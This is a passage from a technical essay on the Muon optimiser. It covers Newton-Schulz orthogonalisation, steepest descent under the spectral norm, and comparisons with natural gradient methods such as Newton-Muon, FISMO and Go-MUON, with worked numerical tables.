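| 1 | 0.701 | 1.114 | 0.721 | 1.090 | 0.696 |
| 0.1 | 0.340 | 0.992 | 0.707 | 1.107 | 0.712 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.140 | 0.471 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.048 |

The values 1 and 0.1 start a factor of ten apart and finish about 2% apart. Muon's polynomial sends 1 to 0.701, so neither value settles at 1, and both keep jumping between about 0.7 and 1.1. The classical Newton-Schulz polynomial, (3σ − σ³)/2, converges to 1, but it multiplies a small singular value by only 1.5 per pass, or 7.6 over five passes. Muon's polynomial multiplies it by 3.4445 per pass, or about 485 over five. Jordan and colleagues made this factor, the coefficient a, as large as they could while keeping the results between roughly 0.7 and 1.3, because errors of that size didn't hurt training.

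Muon updates only the matrices inside the network. Jordan's public code, *Muon optimizer*, sets β to 0.95 by default and updates the other weights with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. These other weights are the single numbers and vectors; the embedding matrix, which turns each word into a vector; and the classifier head, which turns the last layer's vector into predictions.

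### Directions that stay small

The polynomial maps zero to zero, so no number of passes can bring every singular value close to 1. Whether this matters depends on how many singular values are tiny. In *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026) tracked the singular values of momentum matrices in language models of 77 million to 2.8 billion weights. In the largest model, the top singular value of each matrix was often at least ten times the size of the others, which were clustered near zero.

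They also trained models with an exact polar factor restricted to the largest singular values. Compared with full Muon, training was nearly as efficient per token when they kept the top half of the directions, 10–20% less efficient when they kept a quarter, and about 50% less efficient when they kept a tenth. Muon therefore needs accurate singular values for roughly the top half of the directions, and errors in the rest have little effect.

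Five passes may not achieve even that in larger models. After the division by ‖B‖_F, the median singular value fell as models grew, roughly as model size to the power −0.25 in most layers and up to −0.96 in some late ones. If these trends continue, a model 100 times larger would have a median about 3 times smaller in most layers and over 80 times smaller in the worst layers. DeepSeek-V4, a large language model released in 2026, uses ten passes in every layer. Magakyan and colleagues would add passes only to the layers that need them.

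Leaving small directions small can also help. In *A Quadratic Lens on Muon's Polar Update*, Shulgin, Laing and colleagues (2026) point out that plain gradient descent also takes small steps in these directions. Multiplying a tiny singular value by 485 gives a step proportional to its size, whereas the exact polar factor takes a full-sized step even if the weights are already nearly right in that direction. On quadratic losses, Shulgin and colleagues found that a few passes could converge faster than exact orthogonalisation when some singular values were tiny. About a quarter of the singular values in the attention matrices of a transformer trained with Muon were that small.

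Other theory treats the approximation purely as an error. Kim and Oh, in *Convergence of Muon with Newton-Schulz*, prove that Muon converges at the same rate with a few passes as with the exact polar factor, up to a constant factor that approaches 1 very quickly as passes are added. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't rule out cases where the approximation helps.

### Cost and faster versions

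On a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n ≤ m, each pass takes three matrix multiplications and 4mn² + 2n³ operations. For a 768 × 768 matrix, five passes take about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. On a batch of 524,288 tokens, the forward and backward passes through the same matrix take about 1.9 × 10¹², so Muon adds less than 1% to the computation.

Newton-Schulz can take a larger share of running time. *Gram Newton-Schulz* (Zhang, Amsel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it takes between 2% and 17% of training time, depending on the batch size and on how the model is spread over processors. Its work per step doesn't depend on the batch size, so its share is larger when batches are small. Training in 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic also increases the share, because Newton-Schulz still needs 16 bits.

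Zhang and colleagues save time by computing the polar factor as (XXᵀ)^(−1/2)X. Most matrices in a transformer are rectangular, so the n × n matrix XXᵀ is smaller than X. Their method iterates on XXᵀ to approximate its inverse square root and multiplies by X only at the end. In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding can make the smallest eigenvalues of XXᵀ slightly negative, and the iteration then magnifies them until training fails. Recomputing XXᵀ after the second pass prevents this. The method cut orthogonalisation time by 40–50% and changed the models' perplexity by no more than 0.01.

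Du and Su (2026), in *Polar Switch*, replace the repeated fifth-degree polynomial with a few polynomials of much higher degree, up to 65 in one version. Repeated squaring makes these cheap, since each squaring doubles the degree. They compare the ranges in which singular values end up when they start between 0.001 and 1:

| Method | Final range | Operations, square matrix | Operations, m = 4n |
|---|---|---|---|
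| Muon's 2024 polynomial | 0.56 to 1.44 | 20n³ | 65n³ |
| Polar Express | 0.86 to 1.14 | 20n³ | 65n³ |
| Gram Newton-Schulz | 0.79 to 1.21 | 20n³ | 38n³ |
| Polar Switch 3-55 | 0.90 to 1.08 | 16n³ | 34n³ |

The range for the 2024 polynomial includes a final rescaling that centres it on 1. Polar Express uses different coefficients in each pass. The operation counts are lower than those from the formula above because they assume code that computes only half of each symmetric matrix. On square matrices, the two versions of Polar Switch that Du and Su recommend ran 15.5–18.7% faster than Polar Express. Three language models trained with these versions reached about the same final loss as with established methods.

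### Steepest descent under a norm

A norm is any consistent way of assigning a length to a weight change D. The metric M gave one family of norms, √(dᵀMd), but there are others. Write ⟨G, D⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries of G and D, which is the change in the loss to first order. Steepest descent under a norm takes the step that minimises

⟨G, D⟩ + (1/2η)‖D‖².

Split D into a length c and a direction −T, where T has length 1. For any c, the best T is the one that makes ⟨G, T⟩ largest, and that largest value is the dual norm of G. Writing g* for the dual norm, what remains is −cg* + c²/2η, which is smallest at c = ηg*. The step is therefore

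**D = −ηg*T.**

With the norm √(dᵀMd), this gives −ηM⁻¹g, as before.

Now let the length of D be its largest absolute entry. Each entry of T can be anything between −1 and 1 and contributes to ⟨G, T⟩ separately, so ⟨G, T⟩ is largest when T = sign(G). That maximum, the dual norm, is the sum of the absolute entries of G. The resulting update is sign descent, which is Adam without its two moving averages.

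For the spectral norm, write G as the sum of σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the columns of U and V. Then

⟨G, T⟩ = Σ σᵢ uᵢᵀTvᵢ.

If T has spectral norm 1, it can't lengthen the unit vector vᵢ, so uᵢᵀTvᵢ is at most 1 and ⟨G, T⟩ is at most Σσᵢ. This sum of singular values is the nuclear norm of G, and the nuclear norm is the dual of the spectral norm. The polar factor UVᵀ reaches the bound because uᵢᵀ(UVᵀ)vᵢ = 1 for every i. So T = UVᵀ maximizes ⟨G, T⟩, and it is the only maximizer if G has full rank.

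The earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose sign matrix is all ones and whose polar factor is the identity, makes the difference concrete. The table gives the first-order drop in the loss for a step of length 1 in each direction, under three measures of length:

| Direction | Frobenius norm | Largest entry | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.16 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Sign matrix | 3 | 6 | 3 |
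| Polar factor | 2.83 | 4 | 4 |

Each direction is the steepest under its own norm and loses under the others.

Muon follows this rule with B in place of G, except for the step length. Li and Hong (2025), in *A Note on the Convergence of Muon*, observe that exact steepest descent multiplies UVᵀ by the nuclear norm of B, a factor Muon omits. Muon's steps therefore don't shrink with the gradient, so it needs a falling learning rate to reach a minimum precisely. Li and Hong prove that both versions converge, but their bound for the version with the nuclear norm has a noise term that shrinks only with larger minibatches, not with more steps.

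Spectral gradient descent used this direction in 2015, before Muon. Du and Su consider Muon's fast polynomial the main difference between the two methods. Muon also adds momentum, which its developers found necessary for the best results.

### Why the spectral norm suits a layer

Changing a layer's weights by D changes its output for an input x by Dx. The spectral norm of D is the largest possible length of Dx when x has length 1, so limiting it limits how far the output can move for any input of a given length. The Frobenius norm can greatly overestimate this movement. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose singular values are all 1 has a Frobenius norm of about 32, but it doesn't lengthen any input.

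Bernstein and Newhouse turn this into a bound on the loss of a linear model with squared error. Suppose the model has p inputs and q outputs, and every input vector has length √p. If the loss averages the squared error over the outputs and halves it, then

L(W + D) ≤ L(W) + ⟨G, D⟩ + ½(p/q)‖D‖²,

where ‖D‖ is the spectral norm. The exact last term is half the average of ‖Dx‖²/q, and ‖Dx‖² is never more than p‖D‖². Minimising the right-hand side is steepest descent under the spectral norm, and it lowers the loss without any estimate of the Hessian. For deep networks, a similar bound takes much more work.

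Shulgin and colleagues show that if we assume only a single limit on the curvature, the same in every direction, the decrease guaranteed for a polar step is never larger than the one guaranteed for a gradient step. The polar step can decrease the loss more when the curvature is uneven and the gradient's largest singular directions are also the steep ones, because plain gradient descent moves furthest in those directions and so has to use a smaller learning rate.

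The argument for the spectral norm also depends on the layer's input. An embedding matrix receives a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its output is one column of W. Bernstein and Newhouse therefore recommend measuring an update to this matrix by the length of the update's longest column. This supports not using Muon for embeddings, though it doesn't necessarily support using AdamW for them. Jordan and colleagues also excluded the classifier head from Muon because it trained better that way, which theory doesn't explain.

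In an ordinary layer, the typical size of a vector's entries often matters more than its total length. If we measure inputs and outputs by their root mean square, the spectral norm of D is multiplied by √(p/q), so a step of fixed length has to be scaled by √(q/p) to compensate. PyTorch offers three such adjustments for Muon. The first is √(q/p), and the default is the same factor with a minimum of 1. The third, from Moonshot AI, is 0.2 times the square root of the larger dimension, which makes the step's entries about as large as those of an Adam step. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the three factors are 0.5, 1 and about 12.6, so the learning rate has to be retuned when the adjustment changes.

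### Adam and Shampoo without averaging

Without averaging, the older optimisers Adam and Shampoo reduce to the two directions just derived, so each is steepest descent under some norm. Bernstein and Newhouse conclude that neither needs to be understood as an approximate second-order method. Both use only the first derivative of the loss and a norm chosen in advance.

Bernstein and Newhouse also interpret Adam's norm in terms of a layer's output. The largest absolute value in D is the most that any single output can change when the absolute values of the inputs add up to 1. Adam and Shampoo therefore both limit changes in a layer's output, but they measure inputs and outputs differently. Bernstein and Newhouse call these choices "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest choosing a norm for each layer according to its role.

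Their account leaves out the averages that both optimisers use in practice. They suggest that averaging smooths out minibatch noise, but consider its precise role an open problem. The averages clearly help Adam, since it beat sign descent with momentum in Orvieto and Gower's language-model runs.

### The implicit preconditioner

The formula that Zhang and colleagues use to save time also puts Muon's step in the form of a preconditioner times a momentum matrix. If B = UΣVᵀ has linearly independent rows, then BBᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ and its inverse square root is UΣ⁻¹Uᵀ. Multiplying by B gives

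**(BBᵀ)^(−1/2)B = UΣ⁻¹Uᵀ UΣVᵀ = UVᵀ.**

The preconditioner is (BBᵀ)^(−1/2), and it acts on the output side of the layer. If B has more rows than columns, the equivalent form is B(BᵀB)^(−1/2), which acts on the input side.

For the matrix B with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), BBᵀ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and its inverse square root, the preconditioner, has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). The first row of the step is two thirds of (2, 1) minus one third of (1, 2), which is (1, 0). The preconditioner removes what the two outputs' gradients have in common, which Adam's diagonal preconditioner can't do.

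*Delving into Muon and Beyond* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places this step in the family UΣᵖVᵀ, which equals (BBᵀ)^((p−1)/2)B. Plain momentum is p = 1 and Muon is p = 0. Values of p between 0 and 1 partly even out the singular values. For example, at p = ½, singular values of 100 and 1 become 10 and 1.

Shampoo's matrix L resembles BBᵀ, but large gradients that alternate in sign still add up in L and shorten Shampoo's steps. In B they mostly cancel, and the polar factor then scales up what remains, including noise.

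Like SOAP, Muon takes the same step, expressed in the new coordinates, when a layer's inputs or outputs are rotated. If B becomes QBRᵀ for rotations Q and R, its polar factor UVᵀ becomes QUVᵀRᵀ. Sign descent lacks this property. Shulgin and colleagues confirmed the difference by rotating a problem with very uneven curvature, which made sign descent perform worse.

Muon's preconditioner is computed from B, so doubling B halves the preconditioner and leaves the step unchanged. An ordinary preconditioner is a fixed matrix at each step, so doubling the gradient doubles the step. For this reason, leloykun calls rules like Muon's "dualizers" and uses "preconditioner" only for linear maps. Whether (BBᵀ)^(1/2) should be called a metric is a separate question.

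Shulgin and colleagues show how a preconditioner that depends on the gradient can change the speed of training. They study exact polar steps without momentum on a quadratic loss, using the best step size at every step. Let E be the difference between the weights and their best values, and H the curvature matrix, which acts on the rows of E. The gradient is HE, so the preconditioner is (HEEᵀH)^(−1/2), which depends on both H and E. Plain descent is guaranteed to cut the loss by at least a fraction 1/κ(H) per step, where κ is the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. For the polar step, the guaranteed fraction is 1/κ(E). If κ(H) is 100 and κ(E) is 2, the guaranteed cut is 1% for plain descent and 50% for the polar step. If E has tiny singular values, the polar step can be much slower than plain descent.

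Muon's five Newton-Schulz iterations reduce that weakness because they only approximate the inverse square root. The exact preconditioner multiplies a direction with singular value σ by 1/σ, which grows without limit as σ shrinks, while Newton-Schulz multiplies it by at most about 485/‖B‖_F. This cap acts like the damping term in a natural gradient method.

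## When does a Muon step agree with a natural gradient step?

Muon builds its preconditioner, (BBᵀ)^(−1/2), from the momentum matrix B alone and never measures the Fisher matrix, but its step can still point in exactly the direction of a natural gradient step. Du and Su (2026), in *The Newton-Muon Optimizer*, derive conditions for this from a quadratic model of the loss for a single layer. Both conditions assume isotropy (uniformity across directions), one for the layer's inputs and the other for the errors in its weights.

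### The gradient as a product of three matrices

Let W* be a nearby optimum and E = W − W* the error in the weights. Du and Su borrow K-FAC's Kronecker approximation of a layer's curvature, A ⊗ H, where H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, averaged over examples. Near W* the loss exceeds its minimum by ½⟨E, HEA⟩, and the gradient is

**G = HEA.**

The relation G = HEA is exact for a linear model with squared error, where H = I. In a transformer it is only approximate, because H varies between examples and the outputs at different words affect the loss jointly. K-FAC's output factor S corresponds to H. For the usual losses, S differs from H only by leaving out the curvature of the later layers, as the Gauss-Newton matrix does. With H in place of S, the natural gradient step is H⁻¹GA⁻¹, which equals E, so subtracting it from W gives the optimum.

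This step needs H, which Muon doesn't measure. Du and Su get rid of H by assuming that EEᵀ is a multiple of the identity. Then E = cO, where c is a number and O has perpendicular rows of unit length, and

GA⁻¹ = cHO.

A matrix with linearly independent rows factors in only one way into a symmetric positive definite matrix times a matrix with perpendicular unit rows. The second of these is the polar factor, which Du and Su write as msgn. Since H is symmetric and positive definite,

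**msgn(GA⁻¹) = O = E/c.**

The step has the same direction as the natural gradient step for any H. Du and Su call the resulting optimiser Newton-Muon. If A is also a multiple of the identity, dividing by it only rescales the gradient. This leaves the polar factor unchanged, so Newton-Muon becomes Muon.

The agreement is in direction only, because Muon's step doesn't shrink as c does.

With A = I, GGᵀ is c²H², so the preconditioner (GGᵀ)^(−1/2) is H⁻¹/c, the inverse curvature up to a constant, and it cancels the H in G. *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026) contrasts the natural gradient with whitening, which multiplies by the inverse square root of the gradient's covariance. Here the inverse square root gives the natural gradient because GGᵀ contains the curvature squared.

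Noise weakens this argument. The output gradients of single examples have second moment S, which is close to H rather than H². If noise dominates the momentum matrix, the square root gives roughly H^(1/2), and Muon corrects only part of the imbalance between outputs. Adam likewise corrects only part of the imbalance between weights when gradients are noisy.

### What the isotropy assumptions require

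Each entry of EEᵀ is the inner product of the weight errors of two outputs. EEᵀ is a multiple of the identity only if every output's weights are equally far from their best values and the errors of different outputs are perpendicular. Du and Su assume this because it is the least informative assumption available. They find it plausible at the start of training, before the errors have developed any structure, and expect it to become less accurate later. If a layer has more outputs than inputs, the assumption can't hold exactly, because the rank of EEᵀ is too low.

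Random errors satisfy the assumption only on average. Suppose E is a large square matrix of independent, normally distributed numbers, and H and A are both the identity. The average of EEᵀ is then a multiple of the identity, but the singular values of any one E are spread out. Du and Su calculate that a Muon step of the best length achieves about 72% of the possible reduction in the loss. A plain gradient step achieves all of it, because the gradient is E itself. When there are many more inputs than outputs, EEᵀ is closer to a multiple of the identity, so a Muon step achieves more of the possible reduction.

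Du and Su also tried to estimate EEᵀ instead of assuming its form. The exact step for any E is

E = Σ^(1/2) msgn(Σ^(1/2)GA⁻¹), where Σ = EEᵀ.

In one experiment they used a running average of past updates as a stand-in for E, and in another they estimated a diagonal Σ from the sizes of the updates' rows. Neither gave consistent gains over Newton-Muon, and the diagonal version sometimes did worse than Muon. They suggest that the estimates reinforce their own mistakes, because updates that point the wrong way produce a wrong estimate of Σ, and the next update depends on that estimate.

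The assumption about the inputs is easier to check, because training already computes them. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, Du and Su measured A for four weight matrices after 1,000 and 50,000 training steps. Where they could compute the condition number, it ranged from about 2,300 to 8 million, so A was far from a multiple of the identity.

Muon can still match the natural gradient when A is uneven. For a square layer with E = cO, msgn(HEA) equals O exactly when H and OAOᵀ commute. This happens if either A or H is a multiple of the identity. Muon can therefore correct for uneven inputs or uneven output curvature, but generally not both at once.

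### Three cases

A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows what happens when each assumption fails. Let A have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so that its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. Subtracting tQ from the weights, for some direction Q and step length t, changes the loss by −t⟨Q, G⟩ + ½t²⟨Q, HQA⟩. The best t lowers the loss by

⟨Q, G⟩² / (2⟨Q, HQA⟩).

Giving every method its best step length leaves only the directions to compare. The table shows the loss that remains after one step.

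| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight error E | I | diag(1, 3) | I |
| Output curvature H | I | I | diag(1, 3) |
| Loss before the step | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Gradient | 0.21 | 1.07 | 0.81 |
| Sign of the gradient | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Muon | 0 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Newton-Muon | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Natural gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In case 1, the gradient equals A, whose polar factor is the identity, so Muon reaches the optimum even though the inputs are correlated. In case 3, both the inputs and the outputs are uneven. Newton-Muon removes A, and the polar factor then corrects exactly for H, whereas Muon leaves 5% of the loss.

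In case 2 the second output's weights are three times as far from their best values as the first's, so EEᵀ is diag(1, 9) and the main assumption fails. Newton-Muon computes GA⁻¹ = diag(1, 3), which is exactly the step needed, but then replaces it with its polar factor, the identity. For this direction ⟨Q, G⟩ is 8 and ⟨Q, HQA⟩ is 4, so the loss falls by 8 and 2 remains. Muon without the input correction leaves 1.5, so the correction makes the result worse here. Plain gradient descent does better than either version.

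Cases 2 and 3 have the same gradient, with rows (2, 1) and (3, 6). The second row is three times the second row of A, in case 2 because the second output's weights are further from the optimum and in case 3 because the loss is steeper in that output. The natural gradient step is proportional to diag(1, 3) in case 2 and to the identity in case 3. No rule that depends only on G can produce both steps, and adding A doesn't help because A is also the same in both cases. A rule needs separate information about H or E, which K-FAC gets by measuring S.

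### Muon's metric as half of a Kronecker product

The three cases also show which part of K-FAC's metric Muon keeps. In a table of optimisers and their metrics, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement*, give Muon's metric as

**(average of GᵀG)^(1/2) ⊗ I,**

up to a constant. K-FAC's metric is A ⊗ S, so in this reading Muon has a factor for the inputs and the identity in place of the factor for the outputs. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses the output-side form instead, which gives the same step when the matrix is square and invertible.

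In case 1, GᵀG = A², so the input factor is exactly A. The identity is the right output factor because H = I, so the metric is the natural one. If the inputs were isotropic and H uneven, the output form would also be the natural metric. Case 3 would need both factors. Muon leaves 0.20 there because its single factor has to absorb A and H together.

Zhu and colleagues' formula averages GᵀG over gradients, which makes it look like one-sided Shampoo. Muon takes the factor from the momentum matrix it is about to multiply, so the formula describes a typical metric rather than the one Muon uses at any particular step.

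### Newton-Muon in training

Newton-Muon has to estimate and invert A. Du and Su keep a moving average of the inputs' second moment, refresh it and its inverse every 32 steps in their main experiment, and multiply the raw gradient by the inverse before momentum. They add a damping term equal to 0.2 times the average diagonal entry of A. This makes eigenvalues far below that term nearly equal, so the optimiser they train with lies somewhere between Muon and the step they derived. Increasing the damping much further raises the loss towards Muon's.

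One test of Newton-Muon used the Modded-NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a GPT-2-style language model to a target loss in the least time. In a reproduction of the first public record that used Muon, with 124 million weights and 3.25 billion tokens, Newton-Muon reached Muon's final loss in 6% fewer steps. Each step took 1.8% longer, so reaching that loss took about 4% less time. The final losses were 3.261 for Newton-Muon, 3.279 for Muon and 3.380 for AdamW.

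The gains were smaller on later records. On a model of about 275 million weights, Newton-Muon's average loss over four runs was 3.2739, against 3.2787 for Muon, though every Newton-Muon run beat every Muon run. On a model of about 455 million weights, the averages over three runs were 2.9183 for Newton-Muon and 2.9196 for Muon. Contestants had tuned these later configurations heavily around Muon, and Du and Su changed little besides the optimiser, so the comparison favours Muon. Even so, a 6% saving is modest for a correction to a matrix with a condition number in the thousands or millions. The damping may explain part of this, and errors in the other assumptions may explain more.

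Du and Su tested this more directly by comparing single updates to Pythia-70M at steps 1,000 and 50,000 of training. They calculated how much each direction could lower the loss at its best step length, using the exact Hessian for each weight matrix so that the result doesn't rely on the Kronecker approximation. In all four matrices at both checkpoints, Newton-Muon's direction could lower the loss most, followed by Muon's and then the plain gradient's. Muon's direction isn't fully aligned with the gradient, but the loss curves much less along it, which allows a longer step. The curvature is lower still along Newton-Muon's direction. Newton-Muon's advantage over Muon was smaller at step 50,000 than at step 1,000, which fits the expectation that the assumption about E becomes less accurate during training.

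The gap is larger in theory than in these experiments. Du and Su study a least-squares problem in which A has one eigenvalue κ and all the others are 1. Their bound on the number of steps is proportional to κ for gradient descent and Muon, but doesn't depend on κ for Newton-Muon. The problem has H = I and no noise, and the proof lets the learning rate shrink as fast as the error.

### Does Muon discard curvature?

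*FISMO* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) argues instead that the gradient's singular values contain information about curvature, and that Muon, unlike the natural gradient, loses this information by treating steep and flat directions identically.

Du and Su's model suggests that this objection holds only in some cases. If the weights are equally far from their best values in every direction, the correct step has equal length in every direction. The gradient is then larger in steep directions only because of the curvature, and Muon correctly evens it out. The objection holds if the errors are larger in flat directions, as one would expect once training has reduced the errors in steep ones.

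FISMO replaces Muon's norm with one based on the Fisher matrix. Let X and Y be Kronecker factors for the outputs and the inputs. K-FAC's metric sets the length of a step D at the Frobenius norm of X^(1/2)DY^(1/2). Xu and colleagues use the spectral norm of the same matrix, and the direction of steepest descent becomes

**−X^(−1/2) msgn(X^(−1/2)GY^(−1/2)) Y^(−1/2).**

This step also relies on an isotropy assumption. If the factors are exact, so that X = H and Y = A, the matrix inside msgn is H^(1/2)EA^(1/2), and the excess loss is half the sum of its squared singular values. The step agrees with the natural gradient when those singular values are all equal, meaning that every direction contributes the same amount to the remaining loss. Muon with isotropic inputs instead requires every direction to be equally far from the optimum.

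With A = I and H = diag(100, 1), a different optimiser does better under each of the two assumptions. The table again gives the loss remaining after one step of the best length.

| Weight error E | Loss before the step | Muon | FISMO with exact factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 50.5 | 0 | 20.25 |
| diag(0.1, 1) | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the second row, the steep direction is already ten times closer to its best value. In the three earlier cases, FISMO with exact factors would leave 0.13, 2.40 and 0.50, each worse than Muon, though two of those cases suit Muon because they have E = I. Knowing the curvature better doesn't guarantee a step closer to the natural gradient if the method then takes a polar factor.

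Xu and colleagues report that FISMO reached a lower loss than Muon, Shampoo and AdamW on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, and also did best on CIFAR-10. Its updates had condition numbers between 100 and 1,000, compared with more than 10⁸ for Adam and much closer to 1 for Muon. The results suggest that less even steps than Muon's can work better, but they don't show that Fisher information is the reason. FISMO estimates X and Y from gradients averaged over a minibatch, so, like Adam's v, these estimates can mostly reflect the mean gradient when the batch is large.

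Zhu and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the errors stay isotropic. They argue that most of the improvement in loss comes from slow progress along flat directions, while weights oscillate along steep directions without lowering the loss much. If so, updates of roughly equal size in all directions are too small in the flat ones. Their method, LITE, raises the learning rate and changes the momentum along flat directions only. It sped up both Muon and SOAP on language models of 130 million to 1.3 billion weights.

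### Other corrections to Muon

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Mousse*, also object to Muon's equal treatment of all directions, but they take the curvature from Shampoo's matrices L and R. They trained language models of 160 to 800 million weights on 20 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate of every optimiser. At 800 million weights, Mousse's final loss was about 0.012 lower than Muon's. Mousse needed about 12% fewer steps than Muon to reach the same loss, though each step took about 3% longer. This saving is larger than Newton-Muon's, although the models, data and baselines differ.

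Go-MUON, by Che (2026), in *Second-Order Muon Done Right*, uses K-FAC's two factors, measured with the training labels. Leaving out momentum and the final rescaling of the step, the methods compare as follows:

| Optimiser | Curvature statistics | Direction subtracted from W |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | None | msgn(G) |
| Newton-Muon | Inputs, A | msgn(GA⁻¹) |
| FISMO | X and Y, fitted to gradients | X^(−1/2) msgn(X^(−1/2)GY^(−1/2)) Y^(−1/2) |
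| Mousse | Shampoo's L and R | L^(−1/4) msgn(L^(−1/4)GR^(−1/4)) R^(−1/4) |
| Go-MUON | K-FAC's A and S | S^(−1/4) msgn(S^(−1/4)GA^(−1/4)) A^(−1/4) |

Che states that a polar step in K-FAC's full coordinates, with powers of ½ as in FISMO, is still not a natural gradient step. Go-MUON uses a power of ¼, which corresponds to the square root of K-FAC's metric. Che chose this smaller power because it makes the step less sensitive to badly conditioned factors.

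Every method in the table except Muon and Newton-Muon multiplies by its factors again after taking the polar factor. Without this second multiplication, a step can raise the linearised loss. Che gives an example where S and A are both diag(1/9, 9), the momentum matrix has rows (−1, −4) and (−2, −6), and the inverse square roots are applied only before the polar factor. The second multiplication prevents this for any positive definite factors. Newton-Muon omits it, but Du and Su prove that correcting only the input side never gives a step that raises the linearised loss.

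Che's experiments are small. On character-level language modelling with a three-layer transformer, Go-MUON lowered a summary of the training loss by 0.38% on one data set and 3.71% on another, with three runs each. On addition modulo 103, it reached 99% accuracy on unseen examples after 290 steps, compared with 2,320 for Muon, but this result comes from a single run.

Some corrections need less computation because they avoid matrix factors. *Zeta* (2026) divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, as Adam does, and then applies Newton-Schulz. This diagonal correction can't remove the correlations between inputs, which Du and Su found to be large.

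## If every descent rule has a metric, what does the metric reading explain?

Plain gradient descent, Adam, K-FAC and Muon all fit the formula −ηM⁻¹g, or the same formula with momentum in place of g. This is only weak evidence that they approximate a common ideal, because the formula excludes very little. Shoji and colleagues prove that any update pointing even slightly downhill equals an inverse metric times the negative gradient, for some metric.

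### Building a metric for any update

Let y = −g be the negative gradient and u the update before the learning rate. A metric M accounts for u if Mu = y. In that case yᵀu = uᵀMu, which is positive, so the angle between u and y must be less than 90 degrees. Shoji and colleagues show that this condition is also sufficient. Their metric is

**M = yyᵀ/(yᵀu) + Σ nᵢnᵢᵀ,**

where the vectors nᵢ span all the directions perpendicular to u. Multiplying M by u removes the sum and leaves y. M is positive definite because xᵀMx is a sum of squares, which is zero only if x is perpendicular to y and to every nᵢ. The second condition makes x a multiple of u, and u is not perpendicular to y.

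Take the loss w₁² + ½w₂² at the point (1, 1), where the gradient is (2, 1). The update u = (−1, 1) moves w₁ towards its optimal value of 0 but moves w₂ away from 0. The negative gradient is y = (−2, −1), and yᵀu = 2 − 1 = 1 is positive, so a metric exists. With n = (1, 1), M = yyᵀ + nnᵀ has rows (5, 3) and (3, 2), and Mu = (−5 + 3, −3 + 2) = (−2, −1) = y. Under this metric, the steepest descent direction moves w₂ the wrong way. The loss falls if η is below 2/3, but by at most 11%, whereas the Newton step reaches the minimum.

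Shoji and colleagues also prove that every metric with Mu = y has this form, so these metrics differ only in the nᵢ. With two weights, the only choice is the length of n. With the 162 million weights of the model that Frans and colleagues trained, M has about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ independent entries, and one update gives 162 million equations, or one for every 80 million entries.

The theorem describes the direction of a step at one point. A long step can start uphill, cross a ridge and still lower the loss, so a small learning rate is needed in the version for rules that only guarantee a lower loss after each step. For minibatch training, Shoji and colleagues apply the construction to the average update. They credit earlier work on dynamical systems with finding such metrics.

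### Why the form is not evidence of a natural gradient

In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji and colleagues call any rule of this form natural gradient descent, whether or not its metric is the Fisher matrix F. One of their examples is feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random matrices instead of the network's own weights and does not estimate F. They trained a small linear network this way to recognise handwritten digits and computed a metric for its updates.

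Among all the metrics that fit an update, the best-conditioned one has condition number (1 + sin ψ)/(1 − sin ψ), where ψ is the angle between u and y. This is 1 for plain gradient descent, 5.8 at 45 degrees, 131 at 80 degrees and about 13,000 at 89 degrees. It measures how far the update has turned from the plain gradient, not how close it is to the natural gradient. In Sohl-Dickstein's two-parameter example, the exact natural gradient step is 51 degrees from the plain one. The best-conditioned metric that produces this step has a condition number of about 8, while F has one of about 6,900. A metric reconstructed from an update therefore need not resemble F, even when the update is a natural gradient step.

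*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) proposes an even broader form, which splits any change in the parameters into a force multiplied by a metric, plus a bias and noise. The force is usually the gradient, and Frank's "metric" is the preconditioner P in the notation used here. The derivation starts from the Price equation, which biologists use to divide the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a remainder. Natural selection, Newton's method and Adam all become special cases. Frank states that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis". No observation could contradict it, because the bias can absorb whatever the other terms leave over, including an uphill step. Its value lies in comparing algorithms from different fields.

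### What would give a metric content

Surace and colleagues raised this problem for theories of the brain in which synapses follow gradient descent on some cost function. They argue that such a theory predicts very little unless something constrains the metric. In one case they review, measurements of synapses fitted the Euclidean metric, but there were probably too few data to rule out a metric based on the energy needed to change a synapse. They recommend choosing a metric in advance, from some principle, and then checking whether the observed changes are gradient descent under it.

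A metric fixed in advance rules out some descent rules. For example, on the loss ½(w₁² + w₂²), the update u = (−w₁ − w₂, w₁ − w₂) makes an angle of 45 degrees with the negative gradient everywhere, so it has a metric at every point. But with small steps the weights spiral into the minimum, and no single M can produce a spiral on a quadratic loss. Under a fixed M, the error along each eigenvector of M⁻¹H shrinks separately, without turning. The metric for the spiral has to rotate as the weights circle the minimum.

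The Fisher matrix does well by this standard because it depends on the model and its inputs but not on the training labels, so it can be determined before the gradient of the loss. The same is true of K-FAC when it samples labels from the model. Adam's metric depends on past gradients and, slightly, on the current one, whose square has a weight of 0.1% in the new average v at β₂ = 0.999 and 5% at 0.95.

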